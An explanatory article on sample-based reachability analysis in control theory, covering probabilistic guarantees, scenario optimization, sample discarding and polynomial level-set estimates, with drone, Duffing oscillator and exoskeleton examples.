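# Sample-based reachability analysis: how the number of samples governs the probability that a safety guarantee holds

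## What a reachable set is, and what a finite sample can say about it

Reachability analysis, a part of control theory and formal verification, determines which states a system could get into. Engineers use it to check that a machine is safe before they rely on it. If the set of reachable states contains no collision, then no run of the machine leads to one, provided the model used in the analysis is right. The method has also been applied to medical devices. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe an analysis of two versions of an insulin pump's control algorithm. It proved that a patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours under one version, but could not prove this for the other.

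The full reachable set is hard to compute, and for many systems nobody can compute it exactly. Sample-based methods estimate it from the end states of a finite number of simulated or observed trajectories. The safety claims that such an estimate can support depend on the number of trajectories, how they were chosen, and the assumptions made about the system.

### A drone with an unknown load

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule for how that state changes over time. A drone's state might list its position, velocity and tilt, and the rule also depends on quantities that nobody knows exactly. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone (2020) give the example of a quadrotor carrying a payload of uncertain mass through severe wind. The planner must ensure that no reachable state collides with an obstacle.

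In a simpler version of that example, a drone starts at rest on the ground and pushes upward with 15 newtons for two seconds. The drone and its load have a combined mass m between 1.2 and 1.5 kg. The upward acceleration is 15/m − 9.81 m/s², so the height after two seconds is 2 × (15/m − 9.81) metres. The heaviest load gives 0.38 m, the lightest gives 5.38 m, and some mass in the range gives each height in between. That interval is the reachable set of heights. If the room has a ceiling at 5 m, the plan is unsafe, because the drone hits the ceiling if the mass is below about 1.22 kg.

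Wind and an uncertain starting point would enlarge the set. In general the reachable set holds every state that the system can be in at a given time, over every allowed starting state, disturbance and model. For a set of starting states X₀ and a set W of allowed disturbance values, Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, write it as

Reach_t(X₀) = { ξ(t, x₀, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, w(s) ∈ W for all s between 0 and t },

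where ξ(t, x₀, w) is the state at time t on the trajectory that starts at x₀ under the disturbance w. The union of these sets over all times up to some horizon T is the reachable tube.

An unknown mass stays the same for a whole flight, while wind can change from one moment to the next. Lew and Pavone show why this difference matters with a small example. A state starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by the same unknown factor, either 1 or 2. After two steps the state is 1 or 4. An analysis that lets the factor change between steps also includes 2, which the system cannot reach at that step. A simulation avoids this error by drawing the factor once and keeping it for the whole run.

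### What exact and cautious methods cost

In the one-line drone, height falls steadily as mass rises, so two simulations, at the lowest and highest masses, are enough to find the reachable set. Most systems have no such shortcut. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) notes that computing an exact set would take infinitely many forward simulations. Althoff and colleagues point out that, for many types of system, no algorithm can even decide in finitely many steps whether the system ever reaches a given state.

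One classical approach, Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, describes the reachable set through the solution of a partial differential equation, which solvers usually compute on a grid. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the grid sizes for 101 points per state variable. Two variables need 10,201 points, and six need more than 10¹², which takes several terabytes to store a single number at each point. A quadrotor commonly has twelve state variables, which is well above the practical limit of roughly five or six given in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026).

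Set propagation instead wraps the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box, and pushes the shape forward in small time steps, enlarging it each time so that it contains every reachable state. This gives an over-approximation, a set that encloses the true one, so if the over-approximation stays clear of the ceiling, the drone does too. But the over-approximation can include states the system can't reach. When the true set turns, an upright box around it has to include empty corners, and the next step carries those corners forward as if the system could be there. *TERA* (2026), a software framework for this kind of analysis, uses more flexible shapes to counter this "wrapping effect", which otherwise quickly makes the enclosures very conservative. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that set propagation can handle linear systems with more than a billion state variables, but nonlinear ones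 with only tens.

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) enclosed the reachable set of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in all, in about 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated trajectories. The enclosure was looser for a planar arm with ten joints. At the arm's tip it measured 0.84 by 1.23, compared with 0.48 by 0.63 for the simulations, and splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced it only to 0.74 by 0.90. Some of the quadrotor enclosures became infinite over long horizons.

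The true size of the arm's reachable set lies between the two pairs of numbers, because the enclosure overestimates it and the simulations underestimate it.

### Estimates from the inside

A sample, which much of the literature calls a scenario, is one simulated or observed trajectory, or just its end state, from one random draw of the uncertain quantities. N is the number of samples. Apart from numerical error, every sampled end state belongs to the reachable set, because the system reached it. The N sampled end states therefore lie inside the true set but omit any state that no sample reached. For example, ten random masses for the drone give ten heights, and the highest is below 5.38 m unless one of the masses is exactly 1.2 kg.

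This is the wrong direction to err for safety. A single sampled trajectory that hits the ceiling proves the plan unsafe, but trajectories that stay below it, however many there are, don't prove the plan safe without a further argument.

Most methods draw a shape around the sampled points. The simplest is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. The shape can include states that are not reachable. For example, if the only reachable states are 1 and 4, their hull also includes every number between them. The shape can also miss part of the reachable set, since the hull of finitely many points from a ball never covers the whole ball. Drawing a shape therefore does not guarantee a safe estimate, meaning one that contains the whole reachable set, and each method needs a theorem that bounds the error of its shape.

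### What a guarantee can mean

Such theorems come in at least three kinds, and it is easy to read one as another.

The most common kind of guarantee limits the missed probability ε, which is the probability that a new trajectory from the same distribution ends outside the estimated set. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, use the other standard name, violation probability. If ε = 0.01, 99% of future trajectories end inside the set, but the guarantee doesn't restrict where the other 1% end.

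A geometric guarantee limits distance instead. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set, and η denotes the largest such distance that the user will accept. If someone estimates the drone's heights as 0.5 to 5.0 m, the Hausdorff distance to the true interval is 0.38 m because the estimate misses the top of that interval, and it stays 0.38 m however rare the light loads are. Bounding this distance from finitely many points requires some knowledge of how the function behaves between them. Often that is a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. For the drone, one gram of mass shifts the final height by at most about 2 cm. The covering number is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that cover a set. Thirty intervals reaching 5 grams to either side of their centres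 cover the whole range of masses, so thirty simulations at those centres determine every height to within about 10 cm, with no probability involved. With six uncertain quantities instead of one, thirty values of each make 729 million combinations.

The third kind concerns a single real system whose dynamics are not known exactly. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) learn part of a system's dynamics from data, draw many candidate models that fit the data, and build a set that contains the true system's trajectory with high probability. Because there is only one true system, the guarantee does not describe a share of trajectories. It also does not limit the size of the set, so a set that is far too large would satisfy it. Prajapat and colleagues assume that the unknown function has a certain regularity,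 with a known bound, but not that it came from the distribution that generated their candidates.

### Two layers of probability

The samples are random, so the estimated set is random too. An unlucky draw can consist almost entirely of heavy loads and yield an estimate that misses a great deal. No theorem can rule this out, but it can limit how often it happens. The usual statement, as Dietrich and colleagues write it, is

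Pᴺ( V(R̂) > ε ) ≤ β,

where R̂ is the estimated set, V(R̂) its missed probability, and Pᴺ the probability over the draw of all N samples. The number β is the failure probability of the draw, the probability that the samples were so unrepresentative that the stated bound is false. The confidence is 1 − β.

If ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, an engineer who computed a thousand estimates, each from fresh samples, should expect at most about one of them to have more than a 1% chance of missing a new trajectory. The engineer cannot tell from the samples whether a given estimate is a bad one. Over the random draw of both the samples and the next trajectory, the chance that the trajectory falls outside the estimate is at most ε + β, or 1.1%.

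The guarantee assumes that the samples are independent and identically distributed. Independence means that one sample gives no information about the others. A hundred readings from a single flight are not a hundred independent samples, because they share the same load and weather. Identical distribution means that every sample, and the future trajectory that the guarantee covers, comes from the same probability distribution, so flights in calm air do not support a guarantee about flights in a storm. Samples that an algorithm steers towards promising regions also violate the assumption, even when they improve the estimate in practice.

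Lew and Pavone point out that engineers often have only bounds on the uncertain parameters, not a distribution. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, note that the analyst can treat the parameters as random even if they are not. But ε is then a share measured under a distribution the analyst chose. Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, asked which choice is reasonable and studied the uniform distribution on worst-case grounds.

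The choice of distribution can greatly change how often flights hit the ceiling, even when the reachable set stays the same. If every mass between 1.2 and 1.5 kg is equally likely, 6.2% of flights hit the ceiling. If heavier loads are more likely, with a probability density that rises linearly from zero at 1.2 kg, the share drops to 0.38%.

### How many samples it takes

Suppose a random trajectory ends in some region with probability p. One sample misses the region with probability 1 − p, and N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To push that below β one needs N ln(1 − p) ≤ ln β. Dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative, turns the inequality round:

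N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − p).

For small p, the required number of samples is close to ln(1/β)/p. With equally likely masses, there is a 53% chance that ten simulated flights all stay below the ceiling. Reducing that chance to 0.1% takes 109 flights, or about 1,800 with the heavier loads.

| Probability p of the region | N for β = 0.001 | N for β = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 132 |
| 0.01 | 688 | 1,375 |
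| 0.001 | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| 0.000001 | about 6.9 million | about 13.8 million |

Cutting β by a factor of a thousand to gain confidence only doubles the number of samples needed, but a region ten times less likely needs ten times as many. The formula includes neither the number of state variables nor the dynamics, which is a large part of the appeal of sampling for complicated systems.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small system that switches between four modes of behaviour, and only 6 of 5,000 random trajectories reached one particular mode. If 6 in 5,000 is about the true rate, a batch of 500 would miss that mode 55% of the time. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations failed to expose a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily. By the formula, 100 million simulations without a violation support the claim,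 at β = 0.001, that a violation has probability below about 7 in 100 million. That claim may well have been true even though the systems were unsafe.

The argument so far applies to a region fixed before the samples are drawn, but the region that an estimate misses depends on the samples. This gap is easy to close when the estimate is a single number. Let h be the height that a share ε of all flights exceed. If the highest of N sampled flights lies below h, then all N samples missed the region above h, which was fixed in advance. The probability of this is again (1 − ε)ᴺ, so 688 simulations give, with 99.9% confidence, a height that at most 1% of flights exceed. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, brought explicit sample counts of this kind into control theory, and Chen and Zhou credit Khargonekar and Tikku with bounds for the same problem. *Constrained Optimal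 Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) gives the count as both necessary and sufficient.

To estimate the lowest and highest values together, the same work requires (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻¹ × [1 + (N − 1)ε] ≤ β. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, this means 920 samples, compared with 688 for one end alone. An estimate with more adjustable parts can more easily fit its samples too closely, and ellipses and curved boundaries have many more parts than an interval.

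These bounds are a priori because the user fixes N, ε and β before seeing any sample. An a posteriori bound is calculated from observed results, such as the number of fresh trajectories that fell outside a finished set. Prajapat and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to sampled models of the dynamics. In their proof, p is the probability that one sampled model lies close to the real dynamics, and N must be large enough that, with high probability, at least one does.

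### Small probability, large distance

Suppose a reachable set consists of a disc and a thin spike that sticks out of it, and the spike holds 0.1% of the probability. The chance that 700 samples all miss the spike is 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%, regardless of the spike's length. Around a disc of radius 1 m, with uniform sampling, a spike 1 m long and 3 mm wide holds 0.1%, and so does one 100 m long and 0.03 mm wide. An estimate that consists of the disc alone misses 0.1% of the probability in both cases, well within a guarantee that it misses at most 1%. Its Hausdorff error is 1 m in the first case and 100 m in the second.

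The drone example has a milder version of the same problem. With 688 samples, the guarantee allows the estimate to miss the top 1% of heights. That 1% spans 6 cm if all masses are equally likely, but 61 cm if heavier loads are more common. In the second case, the estimate could miss everything above 4.77 m, including the ceiling, and about 7% of the time none of the 688 flights would touch the ceiling.

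*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) identifies thin spikes, cusps and regions of low density as places where an estimate can miss little probability but still have a large distance error. The follow-up, *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026), also explains what would prevent this. If some reachable point lies farther than r from the estimate, the estimate misses all the probability in the ball of radius r around that point. So if every such ball holds at least some probability p, an estimate that misses less than p must come within r of every reachable point. A separate condition is needed to keep the estimate from extending too far outside the reachable set. However, p is hard to know. It shrinks quickly as r gets smaller or the number of dimensions grows, and lower bounds show that in the worst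 case no method that uses only independent end states can avoid the resulting growth in the number of samples needed.

In their simulations with thin triangular starting sets, the average Hausdorff error was within about 7% of the average distance from the triangle's tip to the nearest sample. Nearly all of the error came from this one sharp corner, which the samples had not quite reached.

### Convergence is not a sample count

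Some theorems show that the estimate becomes correct as N goes to infinity. Lew and Pavone proved one for the convex hull of sampled states. If the samples are independent and every open region that overlaps the reachable set has a positive probability of being sampled, then the hull converges to the convex hull of the reachable set with probability one. The theorem requires very few assumptions about the system, and it shows that the method does not systematically miss any part of the reachable set's convex hull.

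The theorem does not give a number of samples to draw, because "some positive probability" can be arbitrarily small. For any N, there is a system that meets the condition but for which N samples are too few. For example, if a spike has probability one in 100 million, the theorem still applies, but a million samples miss the spike 99% of the time. A bound on distance at finite N requires a specific figure in place of "some positive probability", or facts about the system from which a figure follows, such as a Lipschitz constant and a lower bound on the sampling density. Without either, a bound can limit only the missed probability.

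## An ellipse around a chaotic oscillator: scenario optimization

The Duffing oscillator moves along a line, with position x and velocity y. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, use the version

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −0.05y + x − x³ + 0.4 cos(1.3t).

The last term is a periodic push that makes the motion chaotic, so two runs that start almost together can end up far apart. Without the push, the oscillator could come to rest at x = 1 or x = −1. The starting states fill a box around the resting point at x = 1, with x between 0.95 and 1.05 and y between −0.05 and 0.05. The task is to find where the oscillator can be at time 100, after about 21 cycles of the push.

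### The smallest ellipse around the samples

In *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, Devonport and Arcak (2020) proposed simulating the system from N random starting states and taking the smallest ellipse that contains all the end states z₁, …, z_N. Their test case was a medical exoskeleton. Dietrich and colleagues applied the method to the Duffing oscillator with 1,500 samples in their 2026 comparison of methods.

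An ellipse is the set of points z with ‖Az − b‖ ≤ 1, where A is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues and b is a vector. Its area is π/det A, so the smallest ellipse solves

minimize −log det A, subject to ‖Az_i − b‖ ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, N.

In the plane, A has three free entries and b has two, so there are d = 5 decision variables. The problem is convex in these variables, meaning that any weighted average of two allowed choices is also allowed and any local minimum of the objective is global. Standard solvers therefore find the best ellipse reliably. The oscillator's strongly nonlinear equation does not make the problem harder to solve, because the solver receives only the end states, whose coordinates are already fixed.

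The same formula describes an upright box if A is diagonal and the norm is the largest coordinate in absolute value. The smallest and largest sampled values of each coordinate then give the sides, so no solver is needed. A box in n dimensions has d = 2n decision variables.

The goal is to find the smallest ellipse that fails to contain a new trajectory with probability at most ε. This problem is intractable in general, so scenario optimization replaces its probabilistic constraint with N sampled ones. In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) proved that the solution of such a sampled problem violates only a small share of the unsampled constraints, and gave an explicit bound on that share.

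### Support scenarios

Most of the 1,500 end states lie strictly inside the fitted ellipse, and deleting any one of them would leave the ellipse unchanged. A sample whose removal changes the solution is called a support scenario. As Geng, Xie and Modarresi (2019) review in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems*, a convex problem has at most as many support scenarios as decision variables, however many samples it contains.

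The fact follows from Helly's theorem. If finitely many convex sets in d-dimensional space have no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of them have none. Here each point in the space is a choice of the decision variables and represents an ellipse. The ellipses that contain a given sample form a convex set, and so do the ellipses smaller than the optimal one. No ellipse belongs to all these sets, so some group of at most d + 1 of them has no common member. That group must include the set of smaller ellipses, because the optimal ellipse belongs to all the others. The rest of the group corresponds to at most d samples, which are enough to rule out every smaller ellipse, so the other samples are redundant.

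An ellipse in the plane thus has at most five support scenarios. An upright box has at most four, one for each side, and fewer if one sample touches two sides. Grammatico (2016) showed that the maximum is lower than d for some structured problems, so they need fewer samples.

### From five points to a probability

The missed probability is, on average, at most d/(N + 1). To see why, suppose we draw N + 1 trajectories, set one aside at random, and fit the ellipse to the other N. The average missed probability is the chance that the trajectory set aside ends outside this ellipse. That can happen only if it is a support scenario for the full collection of N + 1 trajectories, and at most d of them are. With d = 5 decision variables and N = 1,500 samples, the bound is 0.33%.

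An average does not rule out an occasional bad draw. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, bounded the probability of one. With V for the missed probability of the fitted set, their result is

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The formula assumes independent samples from one distribution, a convex problem and a unique solution. The dynamics do not appear in it.

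For d = 1, the sum is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the formula for a single upper limit on the drone's height. For d = 2, it is (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻¹ × [1 + (N − 1)ε], the formula for the lowest and highest heights together. The theorem extends these formulas to any shape with a convex description.

The proof is easiest when every draw has exactly d support scenarios. Take five particular samples and let v be the missed probability of the ellipse that they define. These five are the support scenarios of the whole draw exactly when the other N − 5 samples fall inside that ellipse, which happens with probability (1 − v)ᴺ⁻⁵. Exactly one group of five plays this role in each draw, and there are C(N, 5) groups, so

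C(N, 5) × E[(1 − v)ᴺ⁻⁵] = 1.

This equation holds for every N from 5 upwards, and the only distribution of v that satisfies it for all of them is the one in which v is at most t with probability t⁵. Restricting the average to ellipses with v > ε then gives the binomial sum. An ellipse in the plane often touches only three or four points, and when some draws have fewer than five support scenarios, the sum is an upper bound rather than the exact probability. Campi and Garatti point out that no tighter bound holds for all convex problems, because this one is exact for problems that always have d support scenarios.

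Boxes also have a more elementary proof, which *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification and Monte Carlo* (Devonport and Arcak, 2019) adapts from a textbook. For each of the 2n faces, the proof takes the outermost strip of states that holds probability ε/(2n). If every strip contains at least one sample, the region beyond each face holds at most ε/(2n), so the box misses at most ε in total. This argument needs N ≥ (2n/ε) ln(2n/β). In the plane, with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, it requires 1,769 samples, while a simpler sufficient bound derived from the binomial sum requires 989.

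### How the count grows

To get that simpler count, apply Chernoff's inequality to the coin tosses. The chance of fewer than d heads is at most exp(−(Nε − d)²/(2Nε)) when Nε is at least d. Expanding the square shows that this is no larger than exp(d − Nε/2), so it is enough to have

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

*Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) states the same condition and credits it to a 2009 paper by Campi and co-authors. An ellipsoid in n dimensions has d = n(n + 3)/2 parameters. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, the sample counts are as follows:

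| State variables | d, ellipsoid | N, ellipsoid | d, box | N, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1,029 | 4 | 989 |
| 6 | 27 | 1,909 | 12 | 1,309 |
| 12 | 90 | 4,429 | 24 | 1,789 |
| 72 | 2,700 | 108,829 | 144 | 6,589 |

Each extra decision variable adds 2/ε samples, or 40 at ε = 0.05. The number of samples grows with the square of the dimension for an ellipsoid and in proportion to the dimension for a box, both much slower than the exponential growth of a grid. Raising the confidence by reducing β a thousandfold adds only 276 samples at the same ε.

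The explicit formula is conservative. Solving the binomial sum numerically gives 616 samples for the plane ellipse instead of 1,029, and about 3,150 for the twelve-dimensional ellipsoid instead of 4,429. For the 1,500 Duffing samples with β = 10⁻⁹, the sum gives ε = 2.1%, slightly below the average bound of 2.3% that Dietrich and colleagues obtained by testing the ellipse on 1,500 new trajectories.

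Devonport and Arcak (2020) compared the bound with measured performance on the exoskeleton, a powered leg brace that helps its wearer stand up over 3.5 seconds. Its model has six state variables and twelve parameters that depend on the wearer's weight, which varied by 5% in the study. They used a variant of the explicit count with e/(e − 1), about 1.58, in place of the 2. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, they needed 1,510 samples for a general ellipsoid and 1,036 for one with its axes parallel to the coordinate axes. They then ran 46,052 more simulations. At each of the three times they checked, both kinds of ellipsoid contained more than 99% of the new end states, although the theorem guaranteed only 95%. Drawing the 1,510 samples took an hour and 16 minutes, and fitting the ellipsoid took 24 seconds.

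Their 2019 study of the same device needed 7,554 samples for a weaker confidence, β = 0.001. It used the strip argument and treated the twelve parameters as extra state variables, which made the box 18-dimensional. Treating the parameters as disturbances reduces the box to six dimensions, and the explicit formula then requires only 757 samples at the same ε and β. The count depends on how many numbers describe the estimated set. Uncertain inputs don't increase it, even if there are infinitely many, as with a wind that varies over time.

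### What the low count gives up

An ellipse has only five parameters, so it can't follow the shape of a complicated reachable set. Chaotic motion stretches and folds the starting box, and an ellipse around the result has to cover the gaps between the folds. The optimization makes the ellipse as small as it can, but the theorem doesn't limit how much extra area the ellipse covers.

Devonport (2023), in *Contributions to the Statistical Foundation of Data-driven Control*, compared shapes on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables. At ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, a general ellipsoid needed 941 samples, an axis-parallel one 846, and a ball centred on the origin, whose only decision variable is its radius, 688. Devonport enclosed the Lorenz states in a region where the third variable runs from 0 to 50, so at least half of any ball around the origin lies outside that region. Using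 the ball to save 253 samples over the general ellipsoid is worthwhile only if each simulation takes a great deal of computation.

Finer shapes need more samples. The theorem requires the problem to be convex in the decision variables, but the set itself need not be convex, so Devonport could also divide the region into 1,000 cells and keep those that contained a sample, which required 32,296 samples.

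As with the disc and its spike, a missed trajectory can end far outside the ellipse. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues argue that enlarging the ellipse to guarantee that it contains every reachable state would require extra assumptions about the dynamics and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The mild growth in the table therefore applies only to a guarantee that limits the probability of missing a trajectory, not how far outside the ellipse it can end.

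### Dropping awkward samples

One stray end state can stretch the ellipse a long way. Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, showed that the user may drop k of the N samples after seeing them and still have a guarantee, provided that

C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k + d − 1.

Every dropped sample must end up outside the final set. Dropping k samples weakens the bound in two ways. The sum has k more terms, because the final set now misses k known samples as well as whatever the draw did not reveal. The factor in front accounts for the user's freedom to search through many subsets of samples to drop and report the one that happens to give the smallest ellipse. The bound holds for any method of choosing them, including a greedy one that repeatedly removes the sample whose removal shrinks the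 ellipse most. Cannon (2017) proposed choosing the samples partly at random, which leads to tighter bounds than greedy or optimal removal.

Dietrich and colleagues quote an explicit formula for a permissible k:

k ≤ εN − d + 1 − √(2εN ln((εN)ᵈ⁻¹/β)).

For the plane ellipse with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, the user may drop none of 1,029 samples, 7 of 2,000, 99 of 5,000 and 4,255 of 100,000. This share approaches ε as N grows, because a large sample gives an accurate estimate of the probability that the dropped points represent.

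In the Duffing experiment, Dietrich and colleagues kept the ellipse's shape fixed and used new samples to adjust only its size, so d was 1. With 1,047 new samples, they dropped 6, and the ellipse's volume fell by 0.2 from 19.5. The explicit formula is conservative here too, since the full inequality would have allowed 15 removals. With 72,347 samples, they dropped 3,231, and the volume fell by 2.6, or about 13%. A smaller set makes it easier to show that a plan avoids an obstacle, but the 4.5% of trajectories dropped in the larger run could really occur, and removing them hides the danger if they are the ones that hit the obstacle.

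### When real inputs differ from the sampled ones

The most serious objection to all these numbers is that ε refers to a distribution the analyst chose. Devonport admits that the choice was made mainly to have a consistent rule for picking sample points. A guarantee that holds for 95% of starting points drawn from this distribution may therefore not hold for 95% of real ones.

A partial answer compares the two distributions. Let p be the density of the sampled starts and q the density of the real ones, and suppose that q is nowhere more than κ times p. Let M be the set of starts whose trajectories end outside the ellipse. The real probability of a miss is then

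∫_M q ≤ κ ∫_M p ≤ κε.

The analyst does not need to know q, only a large enough value of κ, and the bound on the miss probability rises from ε to κε. If real Duffing starts are uniform over some unknown tenth of the starting box, then κ = 10 and a 5% bound becomes 50%. Restoring 5% requires ε = 0.5% under the sampling distribution, which raises the explicit count from 1,029 to 10,290. If the real starts fill only a twentieth of the box and ε stays at 5%, then κε = 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The real miss probability reaches these bounds only if the real starts concentrate on the ones that the ellipse misses.

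For a single uncertain quantity with a roughly known spread, κ may be small. If the sampled values are uniform and the real ones follow a triangular density over the same range, then κ = 2. But κ compounds over time. Suppose an independent disturbance acts at each of 100 steps, and its real density is at most 1.1 times the sampled density. The ratio for a whole trajectory can then reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Over a long horizon, a small error in the disturbance model can therefore void the guarantee that this argument provides.

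Dependence between the inputs can be even worse. In their 2019 exoskeleton study, Devonport and Arcak sampled the twelve body parameters uniformly from a box. If a wearer's weight alone determined all twelve, real wearers would lie on a curve with zero volume in the box, and no finite κ would exist. The samples could then miss every real wearer's trajectory without violating the theorem. Sampling the weight and calculating the parameters from it would avoid this problem.

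The argument gives no protection against a worst-case disturbance. An opponent who chooses the oscillator's initial state, or a gust of wind that hits the system's weak point, is equivalent to a distribution concentrated on a single input, which makes κ infinite. If the ellipse leaves out even one reachable state, the opponent can reach that state every time, however small ε is.

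## Reachable sets that are not convex: polynomial level sets and bounds computed after the fit

A reachable set can be crescent-shaped or split into separate pieces. Half of a ring with inner radius 0.9 and outer radius 1.1 has area 0.63, but the smallest convex set around it is a half disc of area 1.90, so any ellipse that contains the half ring has at least three times its area. If a drone can pass a pillar on either side, an ellipse around both groups of end states also contains the pillar. A planner that relies on the ellipse would then reject the flight, although no trajectory comes near the pillar. The scenario bound for ellipses still holds in both cases, but a closer fit needs a more flexible family of shapes.

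### A polynomial that is small near the samples

Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions*, describe the whole set with one polynomial. Let z(x) be the list of all monomials of degree at most k in the n state variables. For a state (a, b) and k = 2, these are 1, a, b, a², ab and b². The N sampled end states x₁, …, x_N give a matrix of moments, which are averages of products of monomials:

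M = (1/N) Σ z(x_i) z(x_i)ᵀ.

The method then forms

C(x) = z(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ z(x),

a polynomial of degree 2k known as the empirical inverse Christoffel function. The estimated set consists of all x with C(x) ≤ α, where α is the largest value of C at any sample. It therefore contains every sample.

For k = 1, C(x) is 1 plus the squared distance from the samples' mean, measured relative to their spread in each direction, and the level set is an ellipse. For any k, 1/C(x) is the smallest average of p² over the samples that a polynomial p of degree at most k can have if p(x) = 1. If x is far from the samples, p can equal 1 at x and stay close to zero at every sample, so C(x) is large. If x is in the middle of a dense group, p can't fall fast enough to be small at the neighbouring samples, so C(x) is small.

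Suppose half of the end states are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 on a line and the other half between −1.1 and −0.9, as they might be for an oscillator that has almost come to rest at one of two points. With many samples, k = 1 gives the interval from −1.1 to 1.1, including the empty middle. With k = 2, C is about 5.4 at the outermost samples but 76 at zero, so the level set splits into two intervals, from −1.1 to −0.885 and from 0.885 to 1.1, without the user having to specify the number of pieces.

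### What the extra detail costs

Because the samples determine the polynomial, the simple formula for a region fixed in advance doesn't apply. Devonport and colleagues instead use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of sets is. A family shatters a group of points if, for every subset of the group, some set in the family contains that subset and none of the other points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the family can shatter. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. The VC dimension of convex polygons is infinite, because a convex polygon can contain any subset of a group of points on a circle and exclude the rest, however large the group is.

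Polynomials of degree 2k in n variables have D = C(n + 2k, n) coefficients, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The sets on which such a polynomial is at least zero have VC dimension at most D. For any D + 1 points x_i, the values that a polynomial takes at the points form a vector, and all such vectors lie in a space of dimension at most D. There are therefore weights w_i, at least one of them negative, such that Σ w_i g(x_i) = 0 for every polynomial g in the family. If some g were at least zero at exactly the points with w_i ≥ 0, this sum would be positive, so none of the sets can contain those points and exclude the rest.

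A finite VC dimension matters because the number of different selections that the family can make from m points grows only like mᴰ, while the chance that a set with missed probability above ε contains all N samples falls exponentially in N. The bound that Devonport and colleagues use is

N ≥ (5/ε) [ln(4/β) + D ln(40/ε)].

For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, it gives the following counts:

| State variables n | Order k | Polynomial degree | D | N |
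|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 45 | 32,292 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 231 | 156,626 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 3,003 | 2,009,600 |
| 6 | 10 | 20 | 230,230 | about 154 million |

Going from two state variables to six multiplies the count by 62 at order 4 and by almost a thousand at order 10. The user must also choose k before seeing the samples, because the bound covers only one family at a time.

Devonport and colleagues applied the method with order 10 to the Duffing oscillator, using the same starting box and final time as in the ellipse experiments. The estimate closely followed the outline of the 156,626 end states and excluded an empty region among them. The computation took 39 minutes on a laptop and 41 seconds on a 96-core cloud machine. They then simulated 46,052 new trajectories, and only about 0.002% ended outside the estimate, compared with the 5% that the theorem allows.

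The bound is loose because it has to hold for every distribution and for every rule that picks a polynomial from the family. Even for k = 1 in the plane, where the level set is an ellipse, the bound requires 6,222 samples, while the explicit scenario formula requires 1,029.

Ignoring state variables that don't affect safety can reduce the number of samples needed. The group's second example was a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables, of which only horizontal position and altitude mattered for the estimate. Fitting an order-4 polynomial to all six variables and projecting the result onto those two took 2,009,600 samples and 77 minutes on the laptop. Fitting it directly to the two positions took 32,292 samples and 78 seconds, and gave a slightly tighter set.

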